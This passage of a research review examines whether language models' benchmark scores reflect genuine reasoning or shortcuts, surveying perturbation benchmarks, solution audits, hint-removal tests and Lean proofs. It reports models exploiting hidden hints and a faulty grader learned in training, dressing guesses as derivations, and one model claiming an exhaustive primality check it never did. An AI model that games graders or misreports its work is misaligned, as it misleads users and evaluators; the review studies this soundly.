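A question with the numbers 40 and 50 has a load of 3.3, and one with 400 and 500 has a load of 5.3. Controlling for this load removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. The researchers also tried four other prompts, two of which had the model write a short program to do the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant with any of these four prompts.

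These results undermine the general claim that language models score lower on new variants, but they do not show that the other 12 models were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a drop of a few points is hard to detect. Larger numbers in the variants could also lower every model's score, so the agreement among 21 models is weaker evidence of memorisation than it seems. Filling the templates with numbers of the original size would separate the effect of memorised answers from that of harder arithmetic.

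### Irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues found much larger drops when they added a clause that should not change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. On problems with such clauses, Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

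*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran this test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model. Because the original questions were not public, it used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new ones. The drop was almost the same as in 2024. It then used GPT-5.5 to remove every question whose added clause might reasonably affect the answer, such as one saying that 3 of a basketball player's baskets had later been reviewed and counted as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers. On the remaining 117 questions, the models lost only 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

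The rerun suggests that many of the apparent reasoning failures were sensible readings of ambiguous questions. This explanation fits the basketball clause better than the kiwi problem, since smaller kiwis still count toward the total. The filter may also have favored easy questions, because a language model may be more likely to call a clause irrelevant when language models find it easy to ignore. A second model used as the filter kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%. With 117 questions and an accuracy near 95%, the margin of error is about four points, so the added clauses could still cause a small drop in accuracy. Giving the same questions to people would be a better test of which clauses are ambiguous.

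### When the old method no longer works

Changing only the numbers in a problem does not change how to solve it, so a model that has learned the method by rote can still succeed. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) therefore changes competition-style problems from the MATH benchmark in two ways. A simple change keeps the original method valid. A hard change alters the wording only slightly but makes the original method fail. The problems come from the hardest of MATH's five levels, according to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025).

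In an invented example, the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0 factors into (x − 2)(x − 3), so its solutions are 2 and 3. Replacing it with x² − 7x + 12 = 0 is a simple change, because factoring still works and gives 3 and 4. A hard change would be x² − 5x + 5 = 0, which can't be factored using whole numbers and has the solutions (5 ± √5)/2.

The simple version is a control for memorised questions, since a model that had only memorised the answer would fail there too. A further drop on the hard version is harder to interpret, because the new problem is designed to require more difficult skills. The wrong answers can help show why a model failed. A model that answers 2 and 3 to the last equation has probably repeated the old solution, while one that writes (5 ± √3)/2 has chosen a suitable method but made a mistake.

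### Questions that need two facts

Benchmarks of multi-step factual questions also have a shortcut. HotpotQA's questions are meant to require facts from two documents. In 2019, Min and colleagues, and separately Chen and Durrett, showed that many of them could be answered by models that examine one piece of text at a time and so cannot connect two. For example, if a question asks what year a film's director won an Oscar, and only one of the supplied paragraphs mentions an Oscar, a model can find the year without working out who directed the film.

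Even without any documents, language models can skip a step by using associations from their training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to find her birth year, 1984, and then that year's host, the United States. But Johansson's name often appears near "United States", so a model could answer correctly without working out the year.

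Their benchmark, SOCRATES, is meant to exclude such questions. They built it in three steps:

1. They took pairs of linked facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. They avoided pairs with a well-known direct connection between the first and last entity, and names that reveal the middle one, such as "University of Washington".
2. They turned the pairs into about 100,000 incomplete sentences for a model to finish.
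3. They searched 4.8 billion documents from six public training collections and removed every question whose first and last entities appeared in the same document. This left 7,232 questions.

A question counts only if the model answers correctly when asked about each of the two facts separately. To rule out lucky guesses, the question is also asked with the name removed ("in the year the person was born") and is excluded if the model still gets it right. The model must answer without writing down the entity that links the two facts.

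Under these rules, GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.4%. When GPT-4o could write out its steps, it scored 92.8%. The low scores mostly reflect questions whose middle entity is a year, which make up 96% of the dataset. GPT-4o scored 5.7% on those, but 84.5% when the middle entity was a country. Yang and colleagues suspect that models see facts about countries together more often in training. Models may also be able to guess a country from the name of a person or university in ways that the filter missed, whereas a name is little help in guessing a year. The country score is also less certain, because it comes from only 166 questions.

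To see how much shortcuts matter, they built a second dataset with almost the same mix of question types but without the filters. Models scored about three times as high on it. Shortcuts may not explain all of this difference, because entities that appear together in documents tend to be famous, and models may more easily combine facts that they have seen many times.

The strongest evidence that models can combine two facts comes from OLMo 7B, a small model. Its training data is public, so the researchers could confirm that the first and last entities had never appeared together in any training sequence. In 110 cases, the model learned both facts and was unlikely to be guessing. It combined them successfully in 13 of these cases, and in 12 of the 13 it had learned the separate facts first.

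### Looking for the missing step inside the model

A correct answer does not show whether the model found the middle entity on the way, so researchers search its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each word. Yang and colleagues used a method called Patchscopes. They took the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born", inserted it into the model's processing of a different prompt, and checked whether the model then wrote "1984". In Mistral 7B, the method recovered countries more often than years, which fits the difference in accuracy.

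*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and related methods. The logit lens turns a hidden state from a middle layer into a predicted word, as if it came from the last layer. Back-patching copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue from there. Back-patching corrected some wrong answers, which suggests that the model had found the middle entity too late to use it. Pan and colleagues also write that models bypass the middle entity entirely on shortcut-prone questions, citing the SOCRATES experiment. That claim is too strong, because the experiment compared countries with years, not questions with and without shortcuts.

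Finding the middle entity inside a model does not prove that the model uses it. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial facts and tested them on pairs of facts that the models had never had to combine. The logit lens recovered the middle entity from an ordinary eight-layer model, but the model failed to take the second step.

Kohli and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. They corrupted the first half of a question, restored the original hidden state at a single layer, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. They also ran this test on a recurrent-depth transformer, which passes its input through the same layers several times. This model did learn to combine new pairs, and restoring the state during the first pass helped recover the answer.

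### Chains whose last links give away the answer

Kohli and colleagues also nearly mistook a shortcut for deep reasoning. They gave recurrent-depth models a starting entity and a chain of relations, and asked for the entity at the end. Models trained on chains of up to 40 relations seemed to do well even on chains of 80. They then took a chain of 60 relations and replaced its hidden states, one at a time, with states from another chain. Replacements near the end of the chain changed the model's confidence in the answer most. The models were inferring the answer from the last few relations and largely ignoring the rest.

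This can happen when a relation leads from several entities to the same one. Imagine four people, A, B, C and D, and two versions of the relation "reports to":

| Start | Merging version | One step | Two steps | Permutation | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A → C | C | D | A → B | B | C |
| B | B → C | C | D | B → C | C | D |
| C | C → D | D | D | C → D | D | A |
| D | D → D | D | D | D → A | A | B |

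In the merging version, any chain that ends with two of these steps leads to D, so a model can ignore everything before them. In the permutation version, each person has a different target, so four different starts always lead to four different ends.

Kohli and colleagues rebuilt their data this way, with 200 entities and 10 relations that were all permutations. The last few relations then give no information about the answer without the entity that the earlier ones lead to. On the new data, a model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 relations. With more passes at test time, it could follow chains of up to 24, which is still longer than those it learned in training but far short of 80.

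### Questions written by program

Generating new questions by program is a defence against memorisation, but a model can instead learn patterns in the program's output. CLADDER generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, and researchers have used its data in more than 20 other studies. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found several simple patterns in CLADDER's output.

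One type of question gives the probability of an outcome with and without some cause, then asks whether the cause makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer. This is sound when no third factor affects both the cause and the outcome. But it also works on questions that list as many as seven probabilities, even though it ignores all but the first two. In another type, the answer depends only on the wording. The answer to "Does X affect Y?" is always "no", and the answer to "Does X not affect Y?" is always "yes". The program that generates these questions includes a correlation in them but never uses it to work out the answer.

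A random forest trained on features such as the first two probabilities and the presence of certain words got 87% right, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 93.5%. Memorising the questions probably doesn't explain scores this high, since GPT-5.5 did equally well on freshly generated questions (94.7%) and on the four published sets (94.1% to 95.2%). Learned patterns are harder to rule out, because four open models that scored between 52% and 64% before training all exceeded 94% after training on 16,000 CLADDER questions.

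Clarke and colleagues also removed information that a correct solution should need. Five leading models lost at most 4.2 points without the description of what causes what, and they still scored 11 to 21 points above chance without some or all of the probabilities. As with other partial-input tests, these results show only that the remaining text contains clues.

To test the models on new questions, Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench, an independent benchmark of similar questions. GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 52.1%, where guessing gives 50%. Clarke and colleagues take such drops as evidence that the models had learned CLADDER's patterns. But the random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so many of the same patterns work there too, and a model that relied on them should have done well. The language models must have been using something else on CLADDER, either other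 patterns or reasoning that failed to transfer.

The CounterBench scores are also oddly uniform. Every OpenAI model tested, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, with or without extra reasoning. All of them had to answer in one word. The prompt, the benchmark's conventions or its stored answers could partly explain these scores, and having people check a sample of the wrong answers would help to show whether they do. Current models' scores can still drop sharply on new questions, but this drop is not yet good evidence that the models relied on a shortcut that fails on them.

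Clarke and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a generator without such patterns, and suggest keeping generators and their output private. If that is impractical, they recommend training a simple model on the public questions and comparing language models with it. On CLADDER, GPT-5.6 Sol beats a random forest by about 7 points, compared with 43 points over guessing.

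## Auditing how frontier models reach correct answers

New test questions, such as altered mathematics problems, can show whether a model's accuracy carries over to them, but not how the model reached a particular answer. To find that out, researchers can read the model's written solution and check whether the model derived the answer or found it some other way. One large audit suggests that scores on hard science benchmarks overstate how often models derive their answers. How much they overstate it depends on who judges the solutions and what counts as a shortcut.

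### Right answers that skip the tested step

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, audited 3,528 solutions by 11 models to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from competition-level benchmarks and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of very difficult expert questions. The researchers looked for what they call solution hacking, in which the answer is correct but the solution uses a shortcut at an essential step, in place of the ability that the problem is meant to test. They ask three questions about each solution:

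1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the problem is meant to test, and not just an incidental one?
2. Does it avoid using the tested ability, or is it only a different legitimate way of using it?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or does it show only that the answer fits some of the conditions?

The same technique can therefore be legitimate in one solution and a bypass in another:

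| Technique | Legitimate use | Bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Testing candidates | The check rules out all the others | One remembered candidate fits, and the rivals go unchecked |
| Using a known formula | The formula is an accepted starting point | The problem asks the solver to derive the formula |
| Working through cases | The cases cover every possibility | A few cases suggest a general rule |
| Computing numerically | The computation checks a derived answer | The computation replaces the derivation |

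In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the figure matched and stopped. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so its solution gave no reason to exclude them. Ren and colleagues count this solution as a bypass. They do not count a solution to a similar problem that also tested candidates but first derived an equation that any answer had to satisfy, then used it to exclude the other candidates.

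Recall was also common in physics. One model, asked for the shape of a hanging elastic rope with no natural length, got stuck, wrote that it had seen the result before, and answered that the rope forms a parabola. The answer is correct, but the problem was meant to test whether a solver could derive the shape from the law of elasticity.

### The six-primes example

The main example in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* is less convincing. The problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. Consecutive primes of this size are close together, so each must be near the number's sixth root. The model calculated the root as about 200,162, looked for primes between 200,130 and 200,200, and multiplied runs of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues classify this as a bypass because the model used a numerical search instead of the intended number theory and verified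 only that its candidate matched the product.

But if the six numbers are prime and their product is right, no other answer is possible, because every whole number has only one factorisation into primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* uses factoring a large number as an example of a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check by multiplying the factors. The search therefore passes the third question. It arguably passes the first two as well, since estimating the root and testing nearby primes is a sensible way to use the fact that the primes are consecutive.

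The solution would be faulty if the model had reported testing the numbers without doing so. This happened in another solution, where a model reported an exhaustive check that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1867. A model judge accepted the claim, and a human expert found the error by doing the arithmetic.

### Experts and a panel of model judges

Reading thousands of solutions by hand would take too long, so Ren and colleagues built an automatic judge and compared it with human experts. They first prompted a language model to find the essential steps in a solution and decide whether any was a bypass. They used its verdicts to choose 300 solutions, 107 of which it had flagged. The solutions came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and were split almost equally among the three subjects.

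Experts with PhDs in the relevant field then labelled the solutions without knowing the first judge's verdicts. They found bypasses in 35.2% of the solutions overall (45.9% in mathematics, 26.5% in physics and 33.0% in chemistry). Only one expert labelled each solution, so how often two experts would agree is unknown. Some disagreement seems likely, since the experts marked some cases as borderline.

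A panel of the same three models makes the final judgment by majority vote. When one of the three wrote the solution, it doesn't vote, and the other two must both vote to flag it. The judges see the problem and the solution but not the stored answer, so they can't treat a solution as a bypass just because its answer is wrong.

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, only 10.6 percentage points more than a judge that never flagged anything would have. It found 76% of the bypasses that the experts flagged in mathematics, 58% in physics and 44% in chemistry. Judges often mistook a confident explanation for a derivation, whereas experts checked whether the model had derived the answer.

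Ordinary error-checking does not solve this problem. Ren and colleagues also tried a checker that looked for incorrect steps in solutions with correct answers. It flagged about 85% of the bypasses, but also 53% of the legitimate solutions, many of which contained small mistakes.

### Derivation-adjusted accuracy

Derivation-adjusted accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly with a solution that does not bypass the tested step. If b is the share of bypasses among the correct answers, then

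adjusted accuracy = accuracy × (1 − b)

GPT-5.5 answered 48.1% of the questions correctly, and the panel flagged 21.0% of those answers as bypasses. Its adjusted accuracy is therefore 48.1 × (1 − 0.210) = 38.0%, about ten points lower. The table gives percentages for seven of the 11 models.

| Model | Accuracy | Bypasses among correct answers | Adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
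| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

The share of bypasses ranges from 8.2% to 44.1%. The adjustment moves GPT-5.5 from first to third among the 11 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro from fifth to second.

Part of Gemini's rise may come from the voting rule. Gemini is on the panel, so both remaining judges must agree to flag one of its solutions, while any two of the three judges can flag a solution from GPT-5.5, which is not on the panel. In a separate test on 300 solutions, at least two of the three judges flagged 29.5%, and all three flagged 22.0%. Requiring two particular judges to agree would give a rate between these figures, so the rule could lower a panel member's rate by several points. The other two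 judges, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, have the same advantage.

The scoring behind the accuracy figures is also lenient. It accepts any numerical answer within 5% of the stored one, which is reasonable for a measured quantity but counts near misses as correct when the answer is an exact whole number.

### Harder problems and newer models

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions for textbook problems, 28.3% for competition problems and 37.4% for HLE questions. These percentages are of all solutions, including those with wrong answers. The rate rose with difficulty in every subject. In mathematics, it went from 0.5% to 38.3% and then 41.3%.

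The comparison exaggerates the effect of difficulty, because only leading models answered the textbook problems, while older and weaker models such as GPT-4.1 also answered the other two groups. With only the strongest version from each model family, the rates are 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%. They still rise steeply, as one would expect if models turn to shortcuts when they can't find a derivation.

The form of the answer seems to matter too. The rate was 42% on HLE's mathematics questions but 16% on PHYBench, a set of difficult physics problems whose answers are often formulas. A model can easily try out a whole number or the name of a compound, but there are far more possible formulas. Ren and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

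They also compared successive versions of three model families on 289 problems. The table gives the bypass rate for each version, from oldest to newest.

| Family | Versions | Bypass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

One judge from outside each model family scored all of that family's versions. This makes the trend within a family more reliable, but rates can't be compared across families because their judges differed. The changes between the latest versions of GPT and Gemini are small enough to be chance. The rise in shortcuts from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8 is too large to be chance, and every judge the researchers tried found it. Newer models thus tend to take fewer shortcuts, but a new version can take more than the one before it.

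### Are the rates lower bounds?

Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because the panel misses more bypasses than it invents. On the solutions that the experts labelled, it missed 39% of the bypasses (40 of 103) and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate solutions (32 of 190). But legitimate solutions are usually more common than bypasses, so a smaller error rate can still produce more errors. If t is the true bypass rate, the panel would flag

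0.61t + 0.17(1 − t)

of all solutions. This equals t when t = 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.39), or about 30%. The panel undercounts if the true rate is higher than that and overcounts if it is lower. The sample is small enough that the crossover point has a margin of error of about eight points.

At the error rates measured on hard problems, the panel would flag 17% of solutions even if there were no bypasses, and 21% if the true bypass rate were 10%. Yet it flagged only 2.2% of the solutions to textbook problems, so its false-alarm rate on them must be far below 17%. The error rates from hard problems therefore do not apply to easy ones.

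The false-alarm rate may also be lower than 17% among hard problems in general. An earlier version of the judge helped choose the 300 solutions, so the sample contains more suspicious-looking solutions than usual, including legitimate ones that a judge is likely to flag. If the false-alarm rate were 5% and the miss rate stayed the same, the crossover point would fall to about 11%, and most of the rates in the audit would be undercounts.

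In an appendix to the paper, the researchers try to correct for how the sample was chosen. They weight the bypass rates that experts found among flagged and unflagged solutions by how often the earlier judge flagged solutions in the whole audit. For the three strongest models in the original set, this raises the estimated bypass rate from 31% to 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. Using the published error rates for each subject gives smaller increases in mathematics and chemistry, to about 33% in both. The researchers' figures may be higher because they did the calculation separately for each model.

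This correction supports the claim that bypasses are undercounted on hard problems, but it applies to the earlier judge, whose agreement with the chemistry experts was barely better than chance. It also can't be extended to easy problems, because it would imply that more than a fifth of the textbook solutions there are bypasses.

The evidence is therefore reasonably good that the overall rate on hard problems, about a third, is not an overestimate. It is weaker for individual models with low rates. For example, the panel flagged 12.3% of Kimi-K3's solutions, less than the 17% it would flag by mistake if the measured error rates applied. The shares of correct answers in the table, nearly all below 30%, may also be overestimates, because Ren and colleagues do not report how often the panel errs on correct answers alone. Experts could resolve much of this uncertainty by labeling a random sample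 of each model's correct solutions.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

If a model could have derived the answers it guessed, forbidding guesses should lead it to derive more of them. Ren and colleagues tested this by adding one of four sets of instructions to the prompt. The first listed the forbidden shortcuts. The second gave credit only for reasoning that proved the answer, and the third did the same but allowed exhaustive search where search is the intended method. The fourth and strictest required the model to commit to a method in advance and then mark each key step as derived or guessed. All four let the model reply that it could not solve the problem rigorously. The table gives average percentages for the three panel models on competition and HLE problems.

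| Instruction | Accuracy | Bypass rate | Adjusted accuracy | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 22.3 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| List of forbidden shortcuts | 38.3 | 10.5 | 34.8 | 13.2 |
| Prove the answer | 37.6 | 9.6 | 34.1 | 16.5 |
| Prove it, or search exhaustively | 39.8 | 12.6 | 35.1 | 13.1 |
| Commit to a method first | 33.3 | 6.9 | 31.3 | 22.5 |

Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell by 8.2 points and adjusted accuracy by 3.4. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models could not derive most of the answers they had guessed, since otherwise adjusted accuracy should have risen. But about two-fifths of the lost accuracy came from solutions the panel would have accepted, so the instruction also discouraged legitimate work. Most of the drop in adjusted accuracy came from Claude Opus 4.7, which fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, while the other two models lost about a point or less.

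The list of forbidden shortcuts halved the bypass rate but left adjusted accuracy unchanged, so where it prevented guesses, models mainly abstained or answered incorrectly. On competition mathematics, though, the instruction to prove the answer raised adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, which suggests that models could derive some of the answers they would otherwise have guessed.

A model may also abstain because its otherwise sound argument has one gap and the instructions require rigour, so abstaining doesn't show that it was unable to derive an answer. Since the instructions describe what the judges look for, a model could lower its bypass rate partly by writing up its guesses as derivations. Experts would have to read solutions written under these instructions to find out how often that happens.

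### When is guess-and-check a fault?

The ordinary prompt in the audit asked the models to solve the problem step by step, show their reasoning and give a final answer. It did not forbid search or guessing. Developers also train many models with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer however the model reaches it. Ren and colleagues suggest that this reward favours guessing and checking over giving up, though they have not tested the idea by training models with a different reward.

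Whether search or recall is a fault depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A search that finds the six primes and proves them right is acceptable to someone who needs the primes. An examiner testing whether a student can derive the shape of a rope, however, can reasonably object to an answer from memory. Questions that test knowledge are meant to be answered by recall. An early version of the judge flagged 75.5% of the solutions to such questions, and Ren and colleagues advise against using the audit for them.

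A conclusive search also differs from the shortcuts found in earlier tests. The rule "answer 2 to every 'how many' question" fails on a quiz with different answers, whereas the search for primes would work on any similar number. Extrapolating from a few cases is closer to a shortcut in that sense. One model listed the first terms of a sequence (1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9), guessed a formula based on the golden ratio and checked that it fitted. The guess was right, but another sequence could begin the same way and continue differently.

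The strongest models' bypasses were also right surprisingly often. From the audit's figures, GPT-5.5's answer was correct in about 46% of its bypassing solutions and 49% of the others. For GPT-4.1, only 7% of bypasses led to a correct answer. Blind guessing would do much worse than GPT-5.5 did on questions this hard. GPT-5.5 may have remembered the results, checked its candidates well or done some reasoning that it didn't write down. Many of the flags may also reflect how a solution is written, which may have little to do with how the model found the answer.

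### Removing a hint

A written solution may not show what the answer actually depended on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, therefore use a test based on what happens when a hint disappears. They call a solution shortcut reasoning if its answer is right with the hint and wrong without it. They applied the test to three small language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, in three situations:

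- **Open hint.** The prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number, which is the correct one.
- **Hidden hint.** The correct answer appears as the question's index number, and the model learns to use it during reinforcement learning.
- **Faulty grader.** During training, the grader also accepts any answer divisible by 5. Here the researchers remove the fault instead of a hint, and check whether a proper grader would accept the same answer.

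These are the versions for mathematics. The researchers also ran similar tests on questions about computer code.

A solution could contain the correct reasoning and still end with a wrong answer. One model trained with the faulty grader had to find the constant term in an algebraic expansion. It correctly calculated the two contributions, 1 and 15, but answered 15 instead of their sum, 16. A model trained with hidden hints correctly calculated that 39 students took only mathematics. Although the prompt contained no hint, the model then changed its answer to 28, which it called the most fitting answer for "typical problem constraints".

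The hint test can mislabel solutions in both directions. A model that could solve the problem alone may still copy the hint, and the test would label its solution faithful. Chance can also make a solution that didn't use the hint look like a shortcut. If a model ignores the hint and solves a problem in 60% of attempts, it will be right with the hint and wrong without it in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of paired attempts. Repeating each version several times would reduce errors due to chance.

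### Detecting early commitment

Outside an experiment, nobody knows which hint to remove. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for a sign of shortcuts in how a model's confidence develops. They expected a model that uses a hint to settle on its answer early and a model that derives the answer to become confident gradually. Their method has four steps:

1. Cut off the written reasoning after each step.
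2. Add markers that force the model to answer immediately.
3. Measure how strongly the model favours particular first words or symbols for its answer.
4. Plot this confidence over the course of the reasoning and calculate the area under the curve.

The measure of confidence is negative entropy, Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each possible first token (a word or part of a word). If four tokens are equally likely, it is −1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is −0.17, much closer to the maximum of zero. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so it can also detect when a model is confident in a wrong one. A large area under the curve means the model was confident early on.

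The researchers measured the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen shortcut solution higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, where chance gives 0.5. This probability was between 0.78 and 0.95 for mathematics and between 0.64 and 0.77 for code. The method generally did better than having GPT-4o read the written reasoning, though a newer model might notice more. For example, one solution with an open hint treated 17/6 as approximately equal to 3/7, an error a careful reader would catch.

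A model can also become confident early because a question is easy, so early confidence doesn't prove that it took a shortcut. The mathematics questions in the experiment were chosen to be challenging, so the method may produce more false positives on an ordinary benchmark. It might also miss the bypasses in the other audit. A model that searches for six primes doesn't have the answer until the search ends, so its confidence should rise late, as it would in a derivation.

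### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematical proof avoids much of the difficulty of judging solutions because the argument itself is the answer. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that proofs written for people skip obvious steps, but the proof assistant Lean requires every one. Lean is a program that checks whether each step follows from the previous ones, so a lucky guess or a persuasive explanation does not pass.

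On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are:

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, both quantities add up products that take one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. Fast methods exist for the determinant, while the proofs establish that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the table's size n.

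*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) compares the two results. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some positive constant c. OpenAI's proof gives a bound of the same form, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. With logarithms to base 2, a fixed power nᵏ equals 2 to the power k log n. Since (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, the required number of operations outgrows every fixed power of n.

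Most experts already believed that VP and VNP were different, so the answer would have been easy to guess. The proof was hard because the claim covers tables of every size and every way of combining additions and multiplications, so testing examples could not settle it. Lance Fortnow outlines Anthropic's argument in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The argument splits the problem into two cases. It uses the rank of matrices for one and diagonalization for the other, a classic technique that constructs something different from every item on a list.

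Both proofs come with Lean versions, which Aaronson says certify them well beyond the usual standard for a journal article. In another example, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

Lean checks only the proof of a formal statement, so people still have to confirm that the statement matches what they mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A version that allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The checker can also contain bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that users can run on the same proof.

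A Lean proof also may not follow the written argument that accompanies it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the equations of fluid flow. This matters to anyone who relies on the written version, but it matters less for judging whether the AI reasoned, because a formal proof written by AI is a complete derivation whether or not the prose matches it.

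The proofs of VP ≠ VNP show that AI systems can produce long, original derivations that no shortcut of the kinds described here could replace. An inflated benchmark score therefore means that some of the correct answers are poor evidence of reasoning, not that the model cannot reason. The proofs don't show how often a model derives its answers to ordinary exam questions, because they are selected successes and nobody has published a count of the failed attempts.

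## Combining the tests to judge a claim of reasoning

A gain in benchmark accuracy does not guarantee that a model is reasoning, whereas a computer-checked proof is a derivation no matter what produced it. Suppose designers add a component to a model, report that accuracy rose by five points and credit the rise to reasoning. Other researchers then have to check whether the gain is real, whether something simpler would produce it and whether the component works as claimed. No single test can settle all three questions, but different tests fail in different ways, so combining them can rule out more explanations than using any one alone.

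### Is there a gain to explain?

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small language models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks, changing only the random seed, which controls the model's random choices as it writes. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. They varied most on two competition sets, AIME'24 and AMC'23, which have only 30 and 40 problems. Changing the hardware moved some scores by up to 8 points. Several published improvements to one model fell within the range of that model's repeated runs.

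Variation of this size is expected. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 30 problems, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or 8.4 percentage points. Averaging ten runs, the minimum that Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, reduces this to 2.6 points. But all ten runs use the same 30 problems, so averaging doesn't remove the error that comes from having so few.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the noise. QA-GNN, the graph network with a context node, scores 67.80% on OpenBookQA without the science facts. That is 3.0 points above the 64.80% reported for RoBERTa alone in the 2021 comparison, but 0.9 points below the 68.73% that Chan and colleagues got from RoBERTa. Against the higher baseline, there is no gain to attribute to reasoning.

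### What each test can get wrong

In the table, a false positive means that a test points to a shortcut, or to a simpler cause of the gain, when there is none. A false negative means that the test misses one.

| Test | Claim it bears on | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide part of the question | The dataset permits a shortcut | The model works out the hidden part from knowledge | The clue needs both parts | Score of the most frequent answer |
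| Fit a simple predictor | The dataset permits a shortcut | A feature leaks the stored answer | The predictor lacks the right feature | Shuffled answers, and a planted clue it should find |
| Delete the predictable questions | The dataset permits a shortcut | The deleted questions were just easy | The filter misses a pattern | Random removal of equally many questions |
| Balance a feature in artificial problems | The model uses the shortcut | The balanced problems are harder | The model uses another feature | A second model trained on balanced problems |
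| Change the test questions | The model uses the shortcut | The new questions are harder or ambiguous | The shortcut still works on them | New questions that keep the shortcut, people's scores, confidence intervals |
| Audit written solutions | The model uses the shortcut | The judge flags a harmless slip or a valid method | The text hides how the model found the answer | Expert labels on a random sample |
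| Scramble the knowledge graph | The gain has another cause | The frozen network fails on any unfamiliar graph | The scrambled graph keeps part of the signal | A noise input and repeated runs |
| Replace a part with a counter | The gain has another cause | The part reasons but reaches the same score | The counter is too simple or badly tuned | Equal tuning and repeated runs |

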